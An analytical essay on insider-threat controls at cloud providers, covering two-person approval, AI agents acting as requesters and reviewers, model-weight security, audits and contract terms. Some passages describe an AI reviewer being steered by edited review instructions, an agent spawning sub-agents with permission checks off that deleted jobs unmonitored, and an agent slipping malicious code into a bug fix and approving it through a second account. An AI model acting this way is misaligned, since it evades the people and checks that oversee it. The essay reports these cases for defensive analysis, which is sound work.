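Customers can also turn approval off. In *review* mode the agent asks before it changes Azure infrastructure, and in *autonomous* mode it acts and then reports. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, yet lists autonomous as the default for incident response plans. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automating the kinds that people consistently approve. This is reasonable for simple restarts, but consistent approval is weak evidence that the agent is reliable if the approvers weren't reading the proposals. Microsoft doesn't say which mode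 it uses on its own services.

AWS lets customers treat an agent differently from its user. It runs a server through which agents can use AWS, and Microsoft's *azure sre agent* notes that customers can write rules that distinguish requests through this server from direct ones. A company could let an engineer delete a database directly but refuse the same request when her agent makes it through the server. The rule presumably wouldn't stop the agent if it got her credentials and made the request directly.

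### An AI as the second party

An AI can approve requests as well as make them or carry them out. Google's framework already lets software approve an agent's action in well-defined situations. In September, GitHub announced that a code review by Copilot could count towards a project's required approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and an approval lapses if the author adds new code.

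An AI reviewer is fast and doesn't require waking anyone up. According to GitHub, Copilot usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds. AI can also be more consistent than a person in some ways, because it doesn't get tired after 500 requests, isn't friends with the engineer who needs approval, and can't be pressured in person by that engineer's manager. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found far more flaws when told to look for security problems, and a company can include that instruction in every AI review. Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review to turn into rubber-stamping if AI multiplies the amount of code by four to ten.

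An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the change. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent leaves a flaw in 5% of its changes and the reviewer catches 90% of flaws in general. Only 0.5% of changes get through with a flaw if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, but all 5% do if the reviewer misses exactly what the author missed. The concern is practical because GitHub now lets Copilot review changes written by Copilot's own agent (GitHub, 2026). Google requires strict separation between the AI that writes code and the AI that reviews it. That should keep the reviewer from picking up the author's assumptions, though two copies of one model could still share a weakness from training.

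A person can exploit consistency too. If Mara finds wording that gets a harmful change past the reviewer, it may work for every team that uses the same reviewer. She can keep trying if the reviewer's answers vary. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of wrongful approval, 50 attempts would give her about a 40% chance of success. Jonas would probably become suspicious long before the fiftieth, and a company could also set its software to raise an alert.

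The author may also be able to influence the reviewer's instructions. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the version that contains the proposed changes, so that authors can test new instructions. Mara could add code that saves file previews and, in the same change, add a line to the instructions explaining that the saved previews are intentional. Administrators can guard against this by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

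It is also unclear who is accountable if an AI approves something harmful. It could be Mara, the administrator who let the AI approve changes, or the team that runs the reviewer. Jonas might lose his job over a careless approval, which gives him a reason to read the request that an AI doesn't have. Microsoft assigns human sponsors to agents' identities, but a sponsor needn't have seen the request. Keeping track of who is responsible is already a large task. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents with its management service, and listed "who owns each agent" among the questions this raises.

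Access is unilateral unless a second person approves it, so if Mara's only approver is an AI, her access is still unilateral, however good the AI is at finding flaws. An AI review fits better as one of the software checks that zero-touch production already calls for. That review may be enough by itself for restarting a job, since engineers can easily fix a mistaken restart. For a request to read the merger agreement, the AI could point out to Jonas that the command opens a customer's file and leave the decision to him.

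## How much the controls reduce the risk from one insider

Google says its strictest controls help ensure that nobody has unilateral access to its foundational services, the ones most critical to its security. A customer might take this as a broader promise, that no single employee of a large cloud provider can misuse production. The broader claim needs five premises:

1. The controls cover every route to the customer's data.
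2. The approver is independent of the requester.
3. The approver can recognise a harmful request.
4. Exceptions are rare, and somebody sees each one in time to act.
5. The people who run the controls have to obey them too.

Mara can't get the merger agreement by herself if all five premises hold, but she may have a way to reach it if even one fails. Most of the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that the controls make misuse harder to commit and easier to trace, which can be true even if several premises fail.

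### "Majority", "many" and "most"

By Google's own account, its controls don't cover everything. According to its June 2024 paper, "many services" use the latest controls, "the majority" of production workloads run reviewed code, and "most" staff have no shell access. A majority could be anywhere from 51% to 99%. Google describes maintenance through automation, safe proxies or audited emergency access as a "goal", and says individual services might need more time to adopt the latest recommendations. It also lets one person open a shell alone in a lockout.

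Google configures access to each service according to how sensitive the service is and how ready it is for stricter rules. Foundational services come first, and Google says that Borg and its Spanner database also use the highest levels, as do some customer products. This order is sensible because anyone who controlled Borg could start programs across much of production, while an experiment on public data may contain nothing worth stealing.

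The share of workloads under strict control is therefore a poor measure of how well the merger agreement is protected. A thousand loosely controlled experiments are no use to Mara if the file store and everything that can read its files are under strict control. But she could get the agreement through a single forgotten backup job that can read the files and runs under a lax policy.

Suppose 100 equivalent routes lead to the agreement and Mara's employer protects 98 of them. Engineers don't choose a route when they make a mistake, so if mistakes are spread evenly, 98% of them will run into a control. But Mara is choosing deliberately, and the 98 protected routes won't slow her down if she knows about the other two and can use either.

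She may not be able to use either. If her job gives her 10 of the 100 routes at random, the chance that at least one is unprotected is:

1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 19%

The fraction is the chance that both unprotected routes are among the 90 she can't use. If she can use 50 routes, her chance of being able to use at least one of the unprotected ones rises to about 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show that an employer can make a gap less dangerous, even before finding it, by giving each engineer fewer routes.

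Accidents can also expose gaps in the controls, especially when software explores on its own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of a document from the maker of the Claude AI models, describes one case. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so the company learned of the problem only from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

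### When the approver is no real check

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using AI models with internet access and their safeguards removed. In the most serious case, ai.rud.is reports, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it inside a legitimate bug fix and using a second account to approve the change. SLSA warns about this two-account attack, which the agent carried out autonomously.

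The trick should be harder inside a large cloud provider, because the provider issues accounts to known employees, whereas an open-source project may accept accounts from strangers. A more realistic worry at a provider is that a real colleague trusts Mara too much or is afraid to refuse her. Providers can reduce that risk by not letting her choose her approver.

Even an independent colleague may not recognise a harmful request, as the code review experiments showed. To address this, Google has approvers judge single commands where possible, but that helps much less when Mara needs a whole role or hides the theft in a code change.

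### Thirteen colleagues to ask

If one approver refuses Mara, she may be able to ask another. Suppose again that she has 13 possible approvers, but that each now has a 5% chance of wrongly approving her request. The 5% is invented, and the model assumes that the approvers decide independently.

If nobody reports a refusal, she can ask all 13. Her chance that at least one approves is:

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

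Now suppose colleagues report half of their refusals, and that a report ends the attempt. Each time she asks, she has a 5% chance of approval, a 47.5% chance of a refusal that someone reports, and a 47.5% chance of a refusal that nobody reports. Only the last outcome lets her try again. Her overall chance is:

0.05 × (1 + 0.475 + 0.475² + … + 0.475¹²) ≈ 9.5%

So her chance falls from about 49% to about 10%, although her colleagues are no better at spotting a harmful request. The same formula gives results for other rates of reporting:

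| Share of refusals reported | Chance that someone approves | Chance that someone reports her first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 57% |
| 25% | 17% | 82% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| All | 5% | 95% |

Reporting reduces the risk a lot even if colleagues report only a few of the requests they refuse. If they report every one, Mara gets only one attempt, just as she would if software assigned her an approver and allowed no second request.

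Approval software can record refusals automatically, so colleagues don't have to report them. But Mara could ask colleagues in conversation whether they would approve a request before she files it, and the software wouldn't record their answers. Many refusals will also have innocent causes, such as a mistyped cluster letter, so a security team can't treat each one as an attack. It would be more practical to send an alert when someone takes a refused request, unchanged, to a different approver.

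The result also depends on the assumption that reviewers' decisions are independent. If a request would fool either everyone or no one, asking 13 people is no better than asking one, and Mara's chance stays at 5%. If she knows which teammate approves everything unread, she can ask that person first, and reporting by the others won't help. Her real chance depends on how much she knows about her colleagues, and after a few years on the team she probably knows a lot.

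### Two insiders instead of one

Two-person approval can't be expected to stop two people who work together. Its value against collusion is that a thief now needs a partner.

Suppose each of the 1,400 SREs from the earlier outage calculation, in 100 teams of 14, has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal customer data in a given year. (This rate is also invented.) The chance that at least one is willing is about 75%, but the chance that some team has two willing members is only about 0.9%. If a theft needs two willing people on one team, two-person approval cuts the risk more than eighty-fold.

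That is the best case, because it assumes no honest colleague ever approves a theft by mistake. Suppose instead each willing thief can ask 13 colleagues, each with a 5% chance of wrongly approving. If nobody reports refusals, the chance of at least one successful theft in the year is about 49%, down from 75% with no approval rule. If colleagues report half of their refusals, the chance is about 12%. Under these assumptions, honest approvers' mistakes matter far more than collusion.

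The calculation also assumes that each engineer's willingness to misuse access is independent of the others'. But one dishonest engineer could recruit a friend, and an outsider with enough money could approach a whole team. Recruiting is risky because anyone who refuses might report the attempt. A shared motive, such as anger over layoffs, could also make several engineers willing at once.

Requiring approval from another team would make it harder for the thief to recruit an accomplice, because she would know the people there less well. But a senior manager with authority over both teams may not need to recruit anyone. He could order one engineer to make the request and another to approve it, perhaps with a cover story that both believe.

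### Exceptions nobody notices, and the people in charge

Google defends its exceptions by saying that they are few and audited. But an audit can come too late to stop someone from copying a file, and auditors need a record, which a badly designed exception may not leave.

Anthropic had an exception of this kind, though for a filter rather than production access. From May 2025 to April 2026, the outside workers who rate its models' answers used those models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges in that time, according to ai.rud.is. A later review found no evidence of worrying misuse in the transcripts Anthropic still had. A production override that also turned off its own alerts could go unnoticed in the same way.

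The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April 2026. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

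The controls also depend on the engineers who maintain the approval service, the proxies and the system that checks software. If one of them can add herself to a list of approvers or mark a program as reviewed, the other protections rely on her honesty.

Google requires a second person's approval for access to its most critical systems, except in a lockout, when access depends on whoever can use the offline keys. This is probably a good trade-off because those keys are easier to guard than thousands of ordinary accounts, but it means that access doesn't always need a second person's approval.

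### Model weights on rented machines

The weights of an advanced AI model are a more tempting target than one merger agreement. The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief with computing power and knowledge of such a model's basic structure could run it without the developer's restrictions. An outsider might therefore offer an engineer a very large bribe, so an invented 0.1% rate of willing thieves may be too low for weights.

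RAND, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, points out that most people who use a model's weights don't need to read them. A developer can put the weights behind a copy-resistant interface, which lets people use the model without free access to the file. Google's narrow APIs follow the same reasoning. Where such an interface is practical, it should reduce the risk more than approval does, because if it has no command to copy the weights, nobody has to judge whether a request to copy them is honest.

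Weights are also slow to copy, because they can fill terabytes. The techniques behind a model are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that an engineer can pass on such a technique in a conversation. It recommends dividing knowledge so that fewer people have the whole picture, and running formal insider-threat programmes from the third of its five security levels. Two-person approval does little to prevent these leaks, because an engineer can share a technique from memory without using a system that requires approval.

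Anthropic was an early advocate of two-person approval for weights. In July 2023, its *Frontier Model Security* called for it on all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. The arrangement it described was much like Google's access on demand. The company said large technology firms already worked this way and that small AI labs could too. It suggested that governments require the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from to follow its recommended practices.

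By October 2024 Anthropic had a more specific plan for its own weights, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. It intended to combine multi-party authorization with mandatory code review and remove permanent, high-privilege access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published that May, reported that the approval system was in place. An employee who needs the weights has to:

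1. authenticate with a physical security key
2. give a justification
3. get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request

The permission expires automatically. Anthropic claimed only that a thief who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a thief could send out 10 megabits per second without attracting attention, copying two terabytes would take about 18 days. A security team would have far more time than on an unrestricted connection, and the limit doesn't depend on an approver noticing anything. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and published no rate.

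These controls cover Anthropic's employees, but the weights are also on other companies' machines. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it offered its main commercial models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A thief needs only one copy, so the five premises have to hold at every company that has one. Limits that Anthropic sets inside the systems it rents also may not stop the host's staff, who maintain the underlying hardware and software.

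In 2025, Anthropic said its partners must have equivalent security controls, including code review by several people, protection against insider threats, and "access approval controls". It didn't specify whether a second person has to approve access, or how it checks the partners' controls. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August 2026 risk report acknowledges that there are more places to attack as Anthropic adds computing power from providers with uneven security.

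### Does a host's engineer count as an insider?

In late 2025, a critic and several Anthropic employees argued online about whether Anthropic's security policy promises protection against an insider like Mara at a company that hosts Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out the company's commitments on severe risks. Under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered corporate espionage teams and internal employees, among others. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

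Under this definition, an Anthropic employee who is entitled to ask a colleague for access counts as sophisticated, regardless of her hacking skill. The policy therefore excluded many of the people whom two-party authorization is meant to control. Requiring approval still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't promise that it was enough to stop them.

The critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment:

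- Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams.
- Its models seemed to run in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
- A senior executive at one of those companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and have the access logs altered.
- A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

The critic estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year. But the policy covered the attackers it listed whether or not they were strongly motivated.

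Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. The officer declined to discuss particular partners and later said that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the critic's concern.

Another Anthropic employee also said at first that the scenario was outside the policy, because "insider" could naturally include people with authorised access at partner companies. The critic objected that this reading might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when a reader would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. After further questions, the employee said the commitment covered partner staff who could touch the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. The employee had the impression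 that Anthropic was highly protected against these staff, but wasn't responsible for that judgement and didn't know every detail.

These replies are hard to combine, because Anthropic's promise excludes the host's staff only if they are sophisticated insiders. Otherwise, Anthropic has to be able to stop them.

The text supports the critic on who counts as an insider. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's own. But whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether a host's staff could extract the weights. Another participant pointed to Amazon's zero operator access and NCC Group's review of it, and argued that standing next to a server doesn't give someone access to its data. The critic answered that attackers with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. Both points are reasonable.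 Amazon's design makes the attack much harder for an ordinary engineer like Mara than for a team with an executive's backing, time and physical possession of the machine.

The employee said they would push for a clearer policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but the policy doesn't say whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders. The February 2026 risk report repeated the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, and the blog ai.rud.is reports that the August one did too. According to the blog, Anthropic says no developer of the most advanced AI currently meets the higher standard.

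Anthropic said it made the 2025 exclusion because few employees could steal a model, so they didn't add much to the risk. At that level, it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people using an unrestricted model to make weapons, which it thought was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat a model's safeguards than through theft. This is a fair argument about that danger, but it is less reassuring to a developer mainly worried about a competitor getting a copy.

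For AI that could automate AI research, version 3.4 goes much further and recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, wouldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. That would apply the fifth premise to the people at the top. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. The policy also says that companies under a credible shared safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the critic's scenario could fall out of scope again.

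### The missing measurements

None of this evidence measures how much the controls reduce the risk. The Google, Microsoft and Amazon documents discussed earlier include no count of access grants, refusals or insider incidents. Google's 13% estimate is about outages, and Beekley and Bird reported that their team used manual access half as often, so neither figure measures misuse.

RAND's 2024 report scores how feasible different attacks are for different kinds of attacker. The scores are rough averages of expert opinions, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Only two of the 32 people interviewed were insider-threat specialists.

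Anthropic says it has tested its protections for weights with red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, but its 2025 report doesn't give the results. The August 2026 report lists ten controls on weights, including two-party approval, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them without saying which six. A test of a different control, Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use, was more informative. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attacked that system for three weeks and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This shows that a skilled tester could find gaps, but not how often an insider would succeed.

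A few years without a serious insider theft are weak evidence that a provider's controls work, because such thefts are presumably rare even without good controls. Suppose a provider used to suffer one every five years on average, at random times. If its new controls did nothing, it would still have about a 37% chance of going the next five years without a theft, and about a 5% chance of going 15 years. A record can also look clean because a theft went undetected.

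Tests with planted files would produce evidence sooner. A provider could give trusted testers the same job and permissions as Mara, put a harmless file in the file store, and count how many get it before anyone stops them. Staff would know such tests happen but not when. If 2 of 20 testers succeeded, the best estimate of the success rate would be 10%, with a wide plausible range of about 1% to 32%. The testers might also be more or less inventive than a real thief. The provider could still publish the number of attempts and successes without revealing which routes had worked.

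## How customers learn about the controls

Providers can test their engineers with planted files, but their customers can't. The law firm has never met Mara or used her tools, and it can't read the file store's policy. It has to judge the controls from what the provider tells it and what outsiders have checked. It may receive four kinds of evidence:

| What the customer receives | What it can establish | Which services | Which period |
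|---|---|---|---|
| A description | How the provider says its controls work | Those the provider names | Up to the date of writing |
| A contractual promise | What the provider owes, and the remedy if it fails | Those the clause covers | While the terms are in force |
| An auditor's opinion | Whether the controls met set criteria and, in some reports, worked in practice | Those in the report's scope | A past date or period, often a year |
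| A record of access | Particular occasions when staff accessed the customer's data | Those that support such logs | From when logging starts |

Customers usually need more than one of these sources. For example, a customer that finds no entries in its access log still needs a description of the controls or an audit to know whether the log would include someone using an emergency shell.

### Google's papers as evidence

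The detail in Google's papers makes them more believable. Google's engineers describe weaknesses in their own systems, such as the failed provenance lookup, which they are unlikely to have invented to impress customers. Many former employees could also contradict a false account. But a believable explanation of how approval works isn't evidence of how often approvers refuse requests, and the papers give no figures for refusals.

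Google's papers on these controls are also getting old. In August 2026, the online copy of its paper on Binary Authorization for Borg still listed May 2024 as its last update. Its paper on production services dates from June 2024, and its paper on staff access to customer data from February 2025. Google warns in each that its practices may change. In 2026 its engineers wrote about AI agents that help repair production, but neither the Binary Authorization paper nor the customer data paper discusses agents.

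Customers can learn more from comparing versions of a paper than from reading one. In October 2020, Google Cloud (2020) wrote that sensitive access required several employees to cooperate "in some cases", and that it should be "extremely difficult" for one employee to reach customer data alone. By February 2025, Google wrote that staff can't access customer data without another person's approval.

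The detailed conditions changed much less than the summary. In 2020 "some tools" required a second person, and in 2025 staff needed a second person "if required by the tools". Google may have strengthened its summary more than its practice, so customers have reason to ask what changed.

The 2020 version also states more directly what customers can't check. Google Cloud logs exceptions in which unreviewed code runs in a privileged environment, but it said customers can't see these logs. So the law firm couldn't learn from them that Mara had used the emergency override to start a program.

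A provider's description of its controls can be true and still mislead by omission. For instance, the security plan Microsoft gave the US government didn't mention that engineers in China were helping to maintain the systems.

### What AWS promises in its contract

In its standard Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. It also promises not to access that content except where necessary to provide or maintain its services or to comply with the law. These promises apply broadly but are loose. Mara's midnight repair of a broken file store would presumably count as maintenance, and neither promise requires a second person to approve it.

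AWS goes much further for its current virtual machines, which run on hardware and software it calls the Nitro System. In its Service Terms, AWS states that its staff have "no technical means" of reading or copying content on these machines or on encrypted disks attached to them. That statement would be false if an engineer ever did so, however careful AWS's procedures had been. AWS added the clause in May 2023 (AWS, 2023).

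The clause has limits that a customer could easily miss:

- It covers attached disks only if they are encrypted.
- AWS doesn't count resource names, tags or access rules as the customer's content, so a password typed into a tag falls outside the promise.
- AWS also installs its machines in customers' own buildings, under the name Outposts. There it withdraws any commitment that depends on its control of physical security.

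The standard agreement limits what customers can recover if AWS breaks its promise. It excludes liability for the value of a customer's content and caps most other claims at the fees the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months. Suppose an AI developer pays $20 million a year for those services, and a thief copies weights that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4. The developer couldn't claim for the value of the weights, and its other claims would generally be capped at $20 million, unless the law in its country overrides these limits.

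AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version, and customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the services. The promise about Nitro still has some value as evidence, because AWS would lose customers if it turned out to be false, and that risk probably matters more to AWS than the capped damages.

### What an auditor tests

Large cloud providers commonly give customers System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the institute's criteria. An outside accounting firm then examines the controls and gives an opinion. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually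 by examining samples.

AWS's *SOC* page describes three reports, all audited by Ernst & Young:

| Report | Subject | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that matter to customers' financial reporting | Customers and their auditors, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| SOC 2 | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy | Customers with a business need, under a non-disclosure agreement |
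| SOC 3 | A summary of SOC 2 without internal details | Anyone |

A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's conclusion but generally leaves out the individual tests and the failures they uncovered. The law firm needs the full SOC 2 report to see those details.

The opinion covers only what is in scope. In AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), management lists the services and regions covered and asserts that the controls were effective from October 2023 to September 2024. The list includes Amazon S3, the virtual machines and the managed Kubernetes service. Management claims "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, and qualifies its assertion with "to the best of our knowledge and belief".

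A clean opinion doesn't necessarily mean that two people approved each access. The criteria set goals, such as restricting access to authorised people, and management chooses the controls to meet them. An acceptable control might only require a manager to approve each engineer's membership of a permission group. An auditor could confirm that a manager approved Mara's membership three years ago, and she would still have unilateral access today. The firm should therefore read the provider's wording of the control before relying on the auditor's opinion.

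Sampling is also much more likely to reveal that a control has broken down than to catch one thief. Suppose a provider grants production access 1,000 times in a year and the auditor examines 25 grants at random. (Both numbers are invented.) If 100 of the grants lacked approval, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 93%. If ten lacked approval, the chance is 22%, and if Mara's was the only one, it is 2.5%.

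The auditor also needs a complete list of accesses to sample from. If Mara got in through an exception that left no record, even an auditor who examined every entry would miss her access.

Finally, the auditor's opinion always covers a past period. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announced reports on 188 services for the year to 31 March 2026. AWS normally issues the next set, for the year to 30 September, in late November. Each month, it also publishes a letter covering the time since the last SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports. Such a letter is normally the provider's own statement, with no new testing by the auditor.

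Google says independent auditors regularly check its controls on staff access, too. Customers of Google and Microsoft also need to know an audit's scope, the exact control tested and the period covered before they can use the auditor's opinion to answer a question about one engineer.

### NCC Group's two reviews

AWS has also commissioned two NCC Group reviews of its claim that staff can't reach customers' data. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed the Nitro System in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of their report. Natesan and Leadbeater (2025) assessed the managed Kubernetes service in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*.

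In early 2023, Redford and Kuan interviewed several of AWS's most senior engineers, including Nitro's lead developer, and read internal design documents. They considered seven claims, among them that no employee can log in to the machines that run customers' virtual machines, that the administrative interfaces can't reach customers' content, and that only tested and signed software can run. They concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

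Redford and Kuan also described how the design limits the damage a malicious operator could do. Each operator receives a short-lived token for particular machines, and quotas restrict how many machines one person can affect. They said AWS chose a design in which such an attack would do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

The Kubernetes review took six weeks in the second quarter of 2025 and used similar methods. Natesan and Leadbeater marked all eight of AWS's claims "Confirmed". They also reported that the service has no emergency procedure for bypassing its usual access controls, whereas Google has several.

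Neither team did any hands-on testing, and neither could vouch that AWS had built the system as it described it. They also left out several things that would matter to an engineer like Mara:

- In the Nitro review, the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart), Nitro's own hardware cards and the physical security of the data centres.
- In the Kubernetes review, the automated service accounts that can reach the system, and the people who hold those accounts' credentials.
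- In the Kubernetes review, the code that checks operators' commands, including the list of permitted commands, and most of the pipeline that releases new software.

Leaving out the service accounts is a serious gap, because anyone who can act as a service has that service's powers. The list of permitted commands matters too. If Mara had slipped in a "diagnostic report" command that returned customers' passwords, Natesan and Leadbeater could have correctly confirmed that operators can run only listed commands and still missed the one she added.

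Redford and Kuan's argument about incentives is also weak when applied to insiders. They argued that AWS's staff have no reason to have access to customers' data, since that would go against the company's business goals. This is true of AWS as a company, but a competitor's bribe would give Mara a personal reason.

AWS's announcements make the reviews sound more like tests. In 2023, Liguori wrote in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the report "validates" AWS's statements, and AWS used the same word for the Kubernetes review. Both announcements call the work an architecture review, but a hurried reader might still think the reviewers had tried to break in and failed.

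An architecture review can establish whether the system would keep Mara out if AWS built and ran it as described. To learn whether AWS does so, someone would have to examine the running system. They could compare the software on a sample of machines with the approved version, check that two people had approved each recent change to the administrative interfaces, or try to log in. A Type 2 audit can cover some of this work, since it follows controls over a year, but an auditor may test only the controls that management has listed. The Nitro review is also more than three years old, and both review teams warned that they had assessed the system only at one point in time.

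Saidi, an AWS vice president, has announced that the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and mathematical proofs of the Nitro Isolation Engine, a newer component that keeps virtual machines apart. Reviewers could then check the code itself instead of a description of it. A customer would still need technical attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what a machine is running, to know that its own machines use that code.

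### Could one engineer copy the weights?

Suppose a small AI company rents machines from AWS, where Mara now works, and wants to know whether she could copy its model's weights by herself. The company keeps the master copy of the weights in Amazon S3 and loads them onto virtual machines that it manages through Amazon's Kubernetes service.

The evidence is strongest for the copy of the customer's data on the virtual machines. AWS states in its Service Terms that its staff have no technical means of copying that data, and NCC Group found that the design supports this claim. The customer has to make sure it has encrypted the attached disks. There is still no public test of the machines in operation.

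The limits on staff access to S3 are less clear. AWS doesn't name S3 among the services with zero operator access, and the general promise in the Customer Agreement allows access for maintenance. The 2024 SOC 3 report covered S3, so the company should request the current SOC 2 report and check who approves staff access to S3's systems and whether every access needs approval. According to AWS, a customer can also encrypt S3 data so that AWS can't use the keys without the customer's authorisation, which would make those approvals matter less.

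If the Kubernetes settings include a password for the S3 storage, Mara could use it to download the weights as though she were the company. Natesan and Leadbeater confirmed that the design keeps operators away from such settings, but they didn't examine the service accounts or the permitted commands. The company can avoid much of this risk by not storing long-lived passwords in the settings.

She could also seek help from someone in the data centre. AWS says employees have to request time-limited access to a particular layer of the building, and storage devices can't leave until staff have destroyed or wiped them. NCC Group didn't assess physical security in the Nitro review, so the company would have to look for evidence of these controls in the SOC 2 report.

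If the company also sells its model through Amazon Bedrock, which offers AWS customers models from many developers, AWS may hold another copy. The 2024 SOC 3 report covered Bedrock, but AWS noted that the models "are not included in the design of the controls". AWS may have meant only that the controls don't govern what the models produce. The company should ask whether the audited controls protect the stored weights.

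The company can therefore tell its investors that AWS has promised that no AWS engineer can copy the weights from the company's running virtual machines, and that outsiders who reviewed the design reached the same conclusion. It can't yet tell them the same about S3 or Bedrock.

A Google cloud customer would have to ask whether every tool that can read the customer's storage requires a second person's approval. A Microsoft customer would have to ask which Azure access rules require that approval.

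### Questions to ask the provider

Customers of any of the three providers could ask these questions:

| Question | Source that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which services, regions and copies of our data do the controls cover? | The scope of the SOC 2 report, and the contract |
| Can any one person reach our data without someone else's approval, even in an outage? | A contract clause, supported by an audit of that control |
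| Does someone approve each access, or only membership of a group? | The description of the control in the SOC 2 report |
| Who chooses the approver, and what does the approver see? | A written answer from the provider, or a demonstration |
| How many requests did approvers grant and refuse last year, and how often did staff use emergency access? | The provider's own figures, preferably with an auditor's check |
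| Did the auditor find any access without approval? | The test results in a SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| Who can change the approval system, the release pipeline or the list of permitted commands? | An architecture review with those parts in scope |
| Do the same limits apply to service accounts and AI agents? | An architecture review with those accounts in scope, and the wording of the contract |
| Has a tester with an engineer's permissions tried to reach a planted file? | The results of that test |
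| Who accessed our data last month, and why? | Access logs |
| What would the provider owe us after a theft? | The contract |

Customers can easily forget to ask whether the controls cover AI agents. AWS's promise about Nitro covers its "personnel", which may not include an agent with its own account. AWS might well apply the same limits to its agents, since the design is supposed to prevent anyone from getting access, but a customer would want written confirmation.

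Under the standard agreement, AWS isn't bound by any additional terms in its response to a customer's questionnaire, and the agreement supersedes earlier statements on the same subject. A salesperson could truthfully tell the AI company that two people approve all access to S3, and AWS could stop requiring this the following month without breaking the contract. A customer that depends on an answer should therefore try to have it written into a negotiated agreement. A small customer may lack the bargaining power for that, but it can still keep its most sensitive data on the services for which AWS already makes a specific promise.
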